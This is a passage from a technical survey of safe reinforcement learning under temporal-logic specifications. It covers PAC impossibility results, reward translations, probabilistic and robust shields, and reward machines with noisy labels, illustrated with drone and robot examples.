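In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a weaker result at about the same time, that no PAC algorithm works for all safety formulas. Their proof needs only one formula for which no PAC algorithm works, whereas Yang and colleagues show that this is true of every non-finitary formula. In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place. One place is safe, and the other leads to a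 violation with a tiny probability at each step. Most samples look the same whichever place is safe, but a policy that is safe forever in one case is almost certain to fail eventually in the other.

Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. With discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment, but this does not hold for safety formulas. In one of their examples, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities leads to a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0, when the best possible probability is 1.

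### Tests of existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether learning algorithms for LTL need more samples in practice as p falls. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA), for 15 methods in total. The first task was F a in one of the two environments above, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. A run counted as a success if the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula was within 0.1 of the best possible.

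For every method, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but it rose later when p was smaller. The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as p falls. The theoretical minimum grows only in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The tested algorithms needed more samples than this minimum, though Yang and colleagues chose settings that let all of them converge within 100,000 samples. Results were similar on a grid with trap cells, where attempted moves failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

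So the algorithms do learn these tasks, but a user who does not know p cannot tell how far along the curve a training run is.

### Rewards that match the formula only in the limit

Most methods in these tests are model-free, meaning they learn the value of each action without estimating the transition function. They need a reward that leads the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying the specification, and such a reward has proved difficult to find. Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewards based on a Rabin automaton in 2014. Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples to this translation from LTL to rewards, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) recount in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*.

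Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A run succeeds if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so only one kind of event needs a reward. The automaton has two parts. The first may offer a choice of jumps into the second, where the labels determine every move. For F G a, for example, the automaton can wait in the first part and then jump to the second, where a must hold from then on. The agent decides when to jump, treating the jump as one more action.

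The simplest scheme, which Hasanbeig and colleagues used, gives a fixed, discounted reward at each accepting state. But discounting favors speed over reliability. Suppose the drone can take either a crossing that succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends in a crash, or a detour that always arrives eventually but has only a 0.001 chance of arriving at each step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the crossing has an expected return of 0.099 and the detour 0.090. The agent will learn to take the crossing and crash nine times in ten.

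The agent would choose the detour if the discount factor γ were above 0.991. If the detour took a million steps on average, γ would have to exceed 0.99999. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the whole history. There is a small set of states and actions where, for any reward and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the policy that maximizes discounted reward poor at reaching the goal.

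Two other schemes come closer. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes the first, which adds a target state to the product MDP. Every accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent learns to maximise the probability of reaching it. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability one. A run that has 100 accepting transitions and then fails should count as a failure, but with ζ = 0.99 it still reaches the target with probability 0.63. With ζ = 0.9999 this falls to 0.01, but a successful run then needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to get there. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues identify these late rewards as the scheme's main drawback and propose a form of discounting that gives rewards earlier.

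The second scheme, by Bozkurt and colleagues, uses two discount factors, with γ₁ < γ₂ < 1. An accepting state earns 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁, while any other state earns nothing and discounts them by γ₂. A run in which every state is accepting earns a total of 1. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a run that starts in an accepting state and revisits one every 100 steps earns only about 0.51, although both runs satisfy the formula.

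For both schemes, there is a threshold beyond which the policy that earns the most reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Calculating this threshold requires the transition probabilities, which the methods were supposed to make unnecessary. According to Alur and colleagues, users of the first scheme in practice set ζ to a large default value. These methods therefore guarantee that the policy becomes optimal with unlimited training if the setting is beyond an unknown threshold.

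### Which objectives can be learned

The 2021 theorem left open whether such substitute rewards are themselves learnable. A 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues gives a general test for objectives, which are functions that assign a score to each infinite run. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee, because the learner can ignore everything after step H and treat the task as one of fixed length.

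A finite number of steps is enough to approximate a total discounted reward to any chosen accuracy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the total. No fixed number of steps is enough for a non-finitary LTL formula, because its score is either 0 or 1 and can still switch after any number of steps.

If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the run, the objective is "computable", and the learner needs only a bounded amount of computation as well. Yang and colleagues show that the two-discount scheme meets this condition at any fixed setting, and they state that the same proof strategy works for the other schemes. A designer can therefore get a PAC guarantee for the substitute reward, but cannot know whether the policy with the highest expected reward also best satisfies the formula. Moving the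 discount factors closer to 1 makes a match more likely but lengthens H, so the guarantee requires more samples.

Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the meaning of the formula instead. Each "always", "eventually" or "until" expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "always" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the agent has to avoid C for about 100 steps on average rather than forever. This version is also computable and therefore learnable, but it is a different requirement. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that many approaches use finite variants of LTL because full LTL's infinite-horizon properties are difficult to learn.

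Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives a score of 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a grow longer forever, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, but no finite environment produces that sequence with positive probability, so every policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. They know of no objective in use that behaves this way.

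### Average reward and regret

Average reward per step does not shrink later rewards, so it avoids the distortions of discounting. For F a, the agent can receive 1 at every step after it has reached a. The long-run average is then 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other. Alur and colleagues prove that translations to average reward exist for reachability and simple safety formulas, but that no fixed reward rule based only on the labels works for G F a in every environment. An agent that keeps visiting a forever, but rarely, can receive a lower average than one that visits a often but has a small chance of getting permanently stuck.

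*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives a model-free method for a restricted class of formulas called "absolute liveness" formulas. In 2024, Le and colleagues gave a method for all of LTL whose policies become optimal in the limit, but it estimates the transition function.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents the first model-free algorithm that converges to the best reachability probability without a reward translation or a threshold. It is ordinary Q-learning with no discount factor, and with values fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for all other states where a run can end. Discounting normally ensures that Q-learning converges, but the proof here uses the expected time until the run ends, which the learner does not need to know. On standard benchmarks, one version of the algorithm found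 the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method.

The proof assumes that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so the agent cannot keep a run going forever. Chang and Bansal point out that merging each maximal end component into a single state brings any MDP into this form. But finding the end components requires the transition graph, and an agent that learns only by trial and error starts without it.

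The guarantee is also only asymptotic, since the convergence theorem applies to a learner that never stops. Chang and Bansal describe an asymptotic guarantee as close to the best one can hope for with such tasks. The algorithm, however, stops when no estimate changes by more than a chosen amount during an episode. In the headwind example, all estimates for the starting point begin at 0, so a first episode that ends in C changes nothing, and the algorithm would stop without having learned which action is correct.

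*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) does bound performance after a finite number of episodes. The bound is on regret. Each episode's regret is the difference between the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification and the probability under the policy used in that episode, and the total regret is the sum over all episodes. In each episode, the algorithm uses the data collected so far to compute a range of plausible transition probabilities, then follows the policy that would be best under the most favorable ones. With high probability, the total regret after K episodes grows roughly as √K, so running four times as many episodes cuts the average regret per episode by about half.

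This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm must be given a positive lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. Learning is still not safe, because the agent can enter a forbidden state during an episode. The algorithm then returns the agent to the start and continues, which is possible in a simulator but not after a real drone crashes.

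## How much must be known about the transitions for a guarantee to hold?

Most designers know something about the transitions but not their exact probabilities. They may know how wind can affect a drone but not how often each effect occurs, or they may have a simulator that they can sample but not inspect. The table orders these kinds of knowledge from most to least, but only roughly, because a designer can combine them.

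| Known in advance | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | The best satisfaction probability for any LTL formula; any achievable risk limit, from the first step |
| Transition graph | Certain satisfaction of a safety formula, where that is possible |
| Minimum transition probability | The graph itself, with a stated confidence, after enough samples |
| Bound on how long the best policy needs | A PAC guarantee for any LTL formula, without safety during learning |
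| Simulator that can start in any state | A risk limit, with a stated confidence, if a shield exists for the sampled model |
| Data alone | At best, convergence as the data grow without limit |

For the first row, Ding and colleagues' method covers the best policy, and the budget shield covers risk limits. Alshiekh and colleagues' safety games cover the second row. A graph alone does not show whether a risk is 1% or 50%, so limits between "never" and "always" require knowing more than the graph.

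### A threshold from the first episode

A guarantee requires knowing only a little more than the transition graph. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) consider a drone that has to pick up a parcel, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps. Because the task has a deadline, its formula is finitary. The drone can use spare time to earn rewards by monitoring certain cells. The designer knows which next states are possible for every action and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. For instance, a move might reach the intended cell at least 90% of the time and otherwise end in some neighbouring cell.

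Suppose the drone is d moves from completing the task and has k steps left. A slip wastes one step and costs at most one more to undo, so the drone can afford (k − d)/2 slips, rounded down. If it heads straight for the goal, it succeeds with probability at least

Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(k − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, ⌊(k − d)/2⌋

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of k. With ε = 0.1, four moves to go and eight steps left, this is 0.96.

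The learner may take an action only if the bound stays above the threshold in the worst possible next state. With a threshold of 0.7, the drone can still fly anywhere, since at worst it will be five moves from the goal with seven steps left, where the bound is 0.85. One step later, the worst case is five moves from the goal with six steps left. That leaves no room for a slip and gives a bound of 0.53, so the drone has to head for the goal.

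In a simulation of 400,000 episodes with a threshold of 70%, the drone completed the task in 85.3% of episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, rewarded only for completing the task, completed it in 35.8% because it failed so often in the early episodes.

Aksaray and colleagues state as a theorem that every episode meets the threshold, but their rule, like the δ-shield, checks each action separately and does not account for the risk the drone has already taken. For example, a drone might start at the edge of the map, seven moves from the goal, with nine steps left. Flying straight there succeeds with probability 0.77. After five successful moves, it is two moves away with four steps left. The rule now lets it fly one cell back, since the three moves it then needs succeed with probability 0.73. A drone that always makes this detour completes the task with probability of only about 0.66, so the 85.3%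 is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel et al., 2024) avoids this problem by choosing once per episode whether the agent learns freely or follows a fixed policy that aims only to complete the task. The algorithm computes a lower confidence limit on the fixed policy's success rate from its record so far. If this limit is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7, the agent chooses the fixed policy with probability 0.78, because 0.78 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7. This meets the threshold even if every free episode fails, but the guarantee applies only before the random choice, because an episode spent learning freely may fail.

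Before any data has been recorded, the guarantee depends on the same prior knowledge that Aksaray and colleagues use. Lin and colleagues note that no method could guarantee anything about the first episode without some knowledge of the transition probabilities. They also make better use of that knowledge by solving for the worst-case probabilities at each step instead of using the formula above. In one example, this raised the proven chance of finishing a task within 17 steps from 0.36 to 0.80.

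### A smallest probability or a longest wait

Rare transitions prevent a PAC guarantee for most LTL formulas. One remedy is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If a transition is absent from many samples, that is then evidence that it is impossible. If p_min is 0.01, the chance that 1,000 samples of an action miss a particular possible outcome is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. With enough samples, a learner can thus establish the transition graph, and with it the end components, to any desired confidence. The regret bound of Majumdar and colleagues relies on this assumption.

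Samples cannot confirm p_min, the assumed lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities. If a gust has a probability of 0.0003, there is a 74% chance that 1,000 samples will miss it. If they do, a learner that assumes p_min = 0.01 will treat the gust as impossible. The bound must come from another source, such as a simulator's code.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, instead assume a bound on time. They require a number of steps T within which the best policy's probability of reaching an accepting end component is within ε of its probability given unlimited time. If a headwind lets the drone move only once in a million steps, T is in the millions, and the number of samples needed grows with T.

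The algorithm counts a state as known once the agent has visited it often enough. Until then, it treats reaching that state as success. The best policy in this optimistic model is either nearly the best in the real environment or likely to reach an unknown state soon, which yields new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is within 3ε of the best. One ε comes from stopping at T and the other two from errors in the model. The number of steps needed is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The size of the automaton affects the computing time but not the number of samples.

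In an example with eight states, T = 15 and a target error of 0.01, learning took 274,968 steps. The policy was already optimal by step 204,468, but the algorithm needed the remaining steps to establish this. Even the full count is too low for the theorem's guarantee, because the test for whether a state is known compares the required accuracy with the variance of the estimate, while the width of a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation. If the test used the standard deviation, an action with two equally likely outcomes would need more than a hundred million samples.

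Fu and Topcu's guarantee concerns only the final policy. While learning, the agent heads for unfamiliar states, whatever happens there.

### Intervals instead of probabilities

A simulator that can start in any state lets the designer try every action in every state, including those next to a forbidden cell. The resulting counts give ranges for the transition probabilities rather than exact values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their 2026 shield from such ranges.

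They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − τ, however few samples there are. Its upper limit is the probability at which a count as low as the observed one would occur with probability τ/2. The lower limit works the same way for high counts. If a transition never occurred in N samples, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit u satisfies (1 − u)^N = τ/2, so

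u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

For 1,000 samples and τ = 0.05, u is 0.37%. But the guarantee requires the intervals for all transitions to be correct at once. Splitting a total error probability of 5% evenly across 10,000 transitions gives τ = 0.000005 for each and raises u to 1.3%. Making τ 10,000 times smaller therefore makes u only about 3.5 times larger. Reducing u to 0.1% at this τ takes about 12,900 samples of the action.

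Replacing each transition probability with its interval turns the MDP into an interval MDP, the most common kind of robust MDP. It works like a game in which the agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses any probabilities within the intervals that add up to 1. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is safe if it satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − p against every adversary.

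The shield tracks a violation budget as before, but the budgets b(s′) that the agent assigns to the next states must now respect the current budget q in the worst case:

max Σ μ(s′) · b(s′) ≤ q, over all probabilities μ that the intervals allow

The lowest budget that each state needs is also a worst-case value.

In the drone example, the risk limit is 0.001 and the gust was seen once in 1,000 flights. A shield that treats the observed rate as exact allows actions that are certain to crash the drone if the gust occurs, because it calculates their risk as 0.001. The 95% interval for the gust's probability extends to 0.0056, so a robust shield allows a crash probability of at most 0.001/0.0056 ≈ 0.18 if the gust occurs. If the gust's true probability is 0.003, the crash risk from it is at most about 0.0005 with the robust shield, but can reach 0.003 with the first shield.

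If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the soundness theorem guarantees that every policy the shield allows satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment, both during learning and afterwards. If the total error probability of the intervals is 5%, this guarantee holds with 95% confidence. If any interval does not contain the true probability, the guarantee does not hold for any flight.

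This theorem does not contradict the impossibility result for PAC learning, which concerns finding a nearly optimal policy. A sound shield can still exclude the best policies. A shield may also not exist, because the safest policy must meet the limit even in the worst case for there to be one.

This is an obstacle for formulas such as G ¬c. If nothing rules out a sudden jump to the forbidden cell, the adversary can give this jump a probability of 1.3% at every step, and the risk reaches 72% after 100 steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either the graph or p_min. With p_min, sampling can stop once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, because any other outcome would have a probability below p_min. If p_min is 0.01 and an action always has the same result, this takes 1,284 samples at the value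 of τ used above.

### Four shields compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of three tasks:

- In media streaming, an agent that fills a data buffer may use a fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the other version, it has to keep a randomly changing danger level below a limit. The required probability is 0.5 in both.
- In a 15-by-15 gridworld, the agent has to avoid bombs with probability 0.5. In the stricter version, whenever it hits one, it has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with probability 0.99.
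- In Pacman, the agent has to avoid a ghost with probability 0.95, or 0.5 if its own moves sometimes fail.

The shields differed in what they used as a model:

| Shield | Model | Safety threshold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | exact probabilities | met | reference level |
| Point estimates | sampled frequencies, treated as exact | often missed with small and moderate samples | often high |
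| Robust, known graph | intervals and the graph | met wherever a shield existed | low at first, then close to the reference |
| Robust, unknown graph | intervals and p_min | met wherever a shield existed | low at first, then close to the reference |

In the version of Pacman with unreliable moves, small samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. The shield without the graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions.

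The safety abstraction reduces how much the designer has to sample. In Pacman, it keeps 4,624 states and leaves out the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ arrangements. An abstraction can still require many samples. The gridworld has 1,125 state-action pairs, so the largest sample size, 20,000 per pair, requires 22.5 million simulated moves.

Each evaluation covered 15 episodes. A policy that violates the formula in 5% of episodes would complete all 15 without a violation 46% of the time, so the experiments provide little evidence about the 0.99 threshold. The failures of the point-estimate shields are more informative because they appeared even in such a small test.

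The implementation is also stricter than the theory. It raises every next state's budget by the same amount above the minimum, whereas the theory lets the agent divide its budget freely. In the example with two random branches and a budget of 0.5, both branches would get 0.5, which excludes the acceptable policy that does harm only on the left. The shield remains sound but no longer admits every safe policy.

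### A shield that learns along with the agent

An agent that can train only in the real environment cannot sample every action in every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent always starts from the same state and must gather data by acting. The agent knows the transition graph but not the probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

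By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets this threshold, it allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the highest available. The shield keeps no record of past risk, so the probability of a safety violation over a whole episode can exceed 5%.

When an action's risk is known only as an interval, the designer can choose which end of it the shield uses. Suppose the risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. A robust shield may block a safe action forever, because it cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions about which too little is known. An untried action has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it, and the agent then never collects the data that would narrow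 the interval.

To keep the agent exploring, Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, allowed or not. When they restricted these random steps to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from discovering better ones. The unshielded steps rule out any strict limit on risk during training, since a 100-step episode contains about five of them.

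Results from two of the environments show what the adaptive shield can achieve. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it may slip into danger. In the second, it collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table shows the mean reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | No shield | Adaptive robust shield |
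|---|---|---|
| Two roads | 9.57; 40.1% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity well | 30.35; 99.2% | 8.27; 3.9% |

A shield built from the true probabilities let the agent earn 19.86 at the gravity well, with 4.5% unsafe episodes. Without knowing the probabilities, the agent therefore earned less than half of that reward but was almost as safe. On the two roads, the result depended on a long enough lookahead. With 75 steps instead of 100, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe again.

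The shield did less well in a third environment, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and gathered most of its data there. The route therefore looked safer than unexplored alternatives with wide intervals, and the robust shield kept the agent on it. Caution about unknown actions can reduce a policy's safety as well as its reward.

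These results are observations, not guarantees. The study estimates probabilities in three ways, and only one, which is not the default, gives intervals with a stated confidence after finitely many samples. That method needs more data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

### Continuous and learned dynamics

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its possible transitions cannot be listed and counted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) predicts the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error margin, which is wider where data are scarce.

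The shield relies on a backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. Whenever the learned policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the result of the action and of up to N further steps under the backup controller, as a series of regions that probably contain the state.
2. It checks that all these regions are safe and that the last one lies inside the invariant set.
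3. It allows the action if both checks succeed. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over an episode. If the probability of error is 0.0001 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 0.9.

The guarantee holds only if the dynamics do not change abruptly between nearby states, random disturbances stay within known bounds, and the prediction errors are close to normally distributed. The model must also be calibrated, meaning its error margins are wide enough. Most importantly, the designer must supply the backup controller and its invariant set. Verifying that set requires knowing how the system behaves inside it, so the dynamics can be unknown only outside the set.

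At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten test environments. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was calibrated, which is when an agent in the real world most needs protection. In the hardest environment, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the shield overrode the learned policy with the backup controller at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but only through the backup controller's actions. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of this controller and the size of the invariant set.

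*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a ready-made backup controller by training one to minimise the probability of a violation. The method handles every LTL safety formula and has three modes. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent is safe from the start of training. If the agent estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee is that the estimates converge. The safety theorem also assumes that the backup policy is already safe enough in every initial state, and there is no reason to expect this of an untrained policy.

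A further version works with high-dimensional observations. It builds on DreamerV3, a learning system that compresses observations into an internal code and predicts the future in that code. Safety here depends on "correct model calibration", and the method does not ensure that the code keeps every detail that matters for safety. In experiments, this version reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

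### When the environment changes

Brorholt and colleagues state that their environment is static, and every confidence level above depends on the same assumption. A confidence interval describes the process that produced the samples. Suppose a gust occurred on 100 of 10,000 flights, which gives a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. If the probability of a gust rises to 3% in winter, the interval is wrong from the first winter flight. Another 1,000 flights would contain about 30 gusts, but because most of the combined data would still be old, the upper limit would rise to only 1.4%.

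The less a guarantee assumes about the transition probabilities, the more they can change without invalidating it. A safety game built on the graph remains valid however often gusts occur, as long as they cannot push the drone anywhere new. The prior knowledge used by Aksaray and colleagues remains correct as long as each move still succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε and no new outcomes appear. A new crane on the route can invalidate both because it can introduce new outcomes.

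In a robust MDP, the adversary may choose different probabilities at every step, so the soundness theorem also covers an environment that changes over time, provided its probabilities stay within the intervals. Sampling more data makes the intervals narrower, which leaves less room for change. A designer who expects the wind to vary could widen them on purpose, say up to 3% for the gust, but this would make the drone more cautious, and if the intervals became too wide, there would be no shield.

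## What if the labels are wrong or the state is partly hidden?

Shields built from probability intervals tolerate errors in the transition probabilities, but they require that the agent sees the state and that every label is correct. The automaton in the product MDP moves based on labels alone, so a single wrong label can put it in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

### One wrong label

One example is the delivery task F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c on a map where the drone can fly between any two places. Its automaton states are q₀ (no parcel yet), q₁ (parcel collected), q₂ (delivered) and q₃ (failed for good).

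| Labelling error | Automaton state | Correct state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports a too early | q₁ | q₀ | the drone sets off without the parcel |
| reports c over open ground | q₃ | q₀ or q₁ | the task counts as failed from then on |
| misses c in the forbidden cell | unchanged | q₃ | a crash counts as normal flight |

Missed detections matter less for some formulas. Under G F a, the classifier can miss a visit without lasting harm, because later visits also count. But if it keeps occasionally reporting a when a is false, the formula would appear satisfied even if the drone never visited.

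With an imperfect classifier, the proof still holds for the reported labels, so the drone satisfies "the classifier never reports c" with the stated probability. Getting back to real forbidden cells takes one more step. Until the first wrong label, the drone does exactly what it would have done with correct ones, so

P(violation) ≤ p + P(at least one wrong label during the run)

where p is the violation probability proved for correct labels.

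The second term can easily dominate. If a classifier misses a hazard in 1% of encounters and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a miss rate of about 0.01%.

In practice the misses are correlated. A classifier that misses a power line against a grey sky will probably miss it in the next frame too, and on the next grey day. In the extreme case, the classifier never detects 1% of hazards and always detects the rest. A drone that meets the same hazard 100 times then has only a 1% chance of missing it at all, but if it misses it once, it misses it every time. (If it meets 100 unrelated hazards, the figure is 63% again.)

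Correlated errors also make repeated looks less useful. If a single look misses a hazard one time in a hundred, three independent looks would all miss it one time in a million, but three perfectly correlated looks would still all miss it one time in a hundred. Testing has the same problem, since ten thousand photographs from sunny days provide almost no evidence about errors in fog.

### Noise, hidden states and missing definitions

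Labels can fail for quite different reasons:

- **Noisy labels on a visible state.** The drone knows which cell it is in, but the classifier sometimes misreports whether that cell is forbidden. Each cell has a correct label, which enough good data could reveal.
- **A hidden state.** Fog hides the drone's position, or a traffic light is out of the camera's view. Even the best possible classifier can then give only a probability.
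- **Undefined propositions.** The input is an image or a written note, and nobody has specified when "too close to people" is true. The classifier has no correct label to match.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that withholding the true labels from an agent can lower its best achievable return, but only if part of the state is hidden. An agent that sees the full state does not need to be given the labels, because they depend only on things it can see.

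### Reward machines with uncertain propositions

Much of the work on noisy labels uses reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton that changes state based on labels, like the automaton for an LTL formula, and issues a reward with each transition. For example, it might issue a reward of 1 when a robot reaches the office after visiting the coffee machine. The agent learns in the product of the environment and the reward machine, so wrong labels cause the same problems as before.

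An agent with uncertain labels does not know which state the machine is in. Li and colleagues compare several ways to estimate it, both in the 2024 paper and in an earlier one, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022):

1. Take the most likely label at each step and move the machine as if that label were correct.
2. Keep a probability for each machine state and update it at every step, treating the labels at different steps as independent. This is called independent belief updating.
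3. Track the machine state directly, by training a neural network with memory to predict it from the whole history.

Independent updating can give badly wrong probabilities. In one task, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. Its model gives one cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Under independent updating, the probability that the robot has gold rises to 0.51 after two digs there and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

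A kitchen task has the same problem. A robot must make sure three chores are done, and each has a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot cannot check until it enters the kitchen. After ten steps outside, independent updating raises the probability that each chore is done to 0.98.

The table shows how trained agents behaved. In the traffic-light task, a car with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package and return without running a red light.

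| Task | Most likely label | Independent updating | Tracking the machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | often digs up pyrite, then heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in one cell | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | often reverses through red lights | makes progress | close to an agent with true labels |
| Kitchen | makes progress | often stays outside the kitchen | close to an agent with true labels |

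In gold mining, "tracking" is a handwritten correction that counts only the first dig in each cell.

The most worrying result is the car that reverses through the intersection. While reversing, it cannot see the light, and if the light is green more often than red, the most likely label is "no violation". Training rewarded the car for moving into a situation where its labels were wrong. A classifier's error rate on ordinary driving would not have predicted this, so the probability of a wrong label has to be estimated from runs of the trained policy.

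Tracking improves average performance but gives no safety guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that it is "consistent" even when part of the state is hidden, which means some ideal estimator would produce the correct probabilities. The other two methods lack this property. The 2022 paper also shows that, under some assumptions, the resulting policy is optimal if training fully optimises both the predictions and the policy. Neither result bounds the errors of a trained network.

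The method also needs true rewards during training. In the 2024 experiments outside gold mining, the networks learned from 2,000 episodes per task with the true machine states recorded. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from such data. In a safety task, the transition into the failure state is likely to be that rare.

### Learning the labels and the task together

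In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent starts without knowing either the labels or the reward machine. It keeps a probability that each proposition is true in each state, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading. It treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. Meanwhile, it searches for the smallest reward machine that explains the rewards so far. If the label estimates change significantly, it discards the machine and starts the search again.

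The method assumes that the truth values of propositions are independent, both within a state and between states. On a city map they are not, since forbidden cells cluster around buildings. The updates also treat every reading as independent evidence. Suppose a sensor reports that proposition c is true in 80% of readings when it is true and in 20% when it is false. Three positive reports in a row raise the estimated probability of c from 50% to 98%. If the same shadow caused all three reports, the estimate is wrong, and further readings will strengthen it.

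One false label can mean that no reward machine fits the agent's experience. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, a robot has to take coffee to an office without meeting an obstacle, and the sensor falsely reports an obstacle in one free cell. A successful trip through that cell and a failed trip through real obstacles then produce the same sequence of labels: coffee, obstacle, office. Only the successful trip earns a reward, so no reward machine based on these labels can give the correct reward for both.

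Their theorem guarantees only that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy in the limit, with probability one. This requires the estimated labels to be correct in every state after some finite number of episodes. Each episode must also last at least 2^(m+1) · (k + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and k the number of machine states. For the example above, with ten cells and a four-state machine, that is 10,239 steps. For the 108-cell office in one of the experiments, it is more than 10³² steps, but the episodes there lasted at most 2,000. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can work with episodes far shorter than the theorem requires.

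In simulated floor plans, a robot had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. With label updates, the median number of training steps was between 40,100 and 48,900, depending on the sensor. Without updates it was 189,900, even after the researchers excluded 12 of the 75 floor plans because the search for a machine took too long. In the 108-cell office, a sensor that was always wrong worked about as well as one that was always right, because the agent knew which kind it had. The simulated readings always followed the error rates the agent assumed. A persistent shadow would violate that assumption, and the paper leaves such cases to future work.

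### Learning the task from noisy labels

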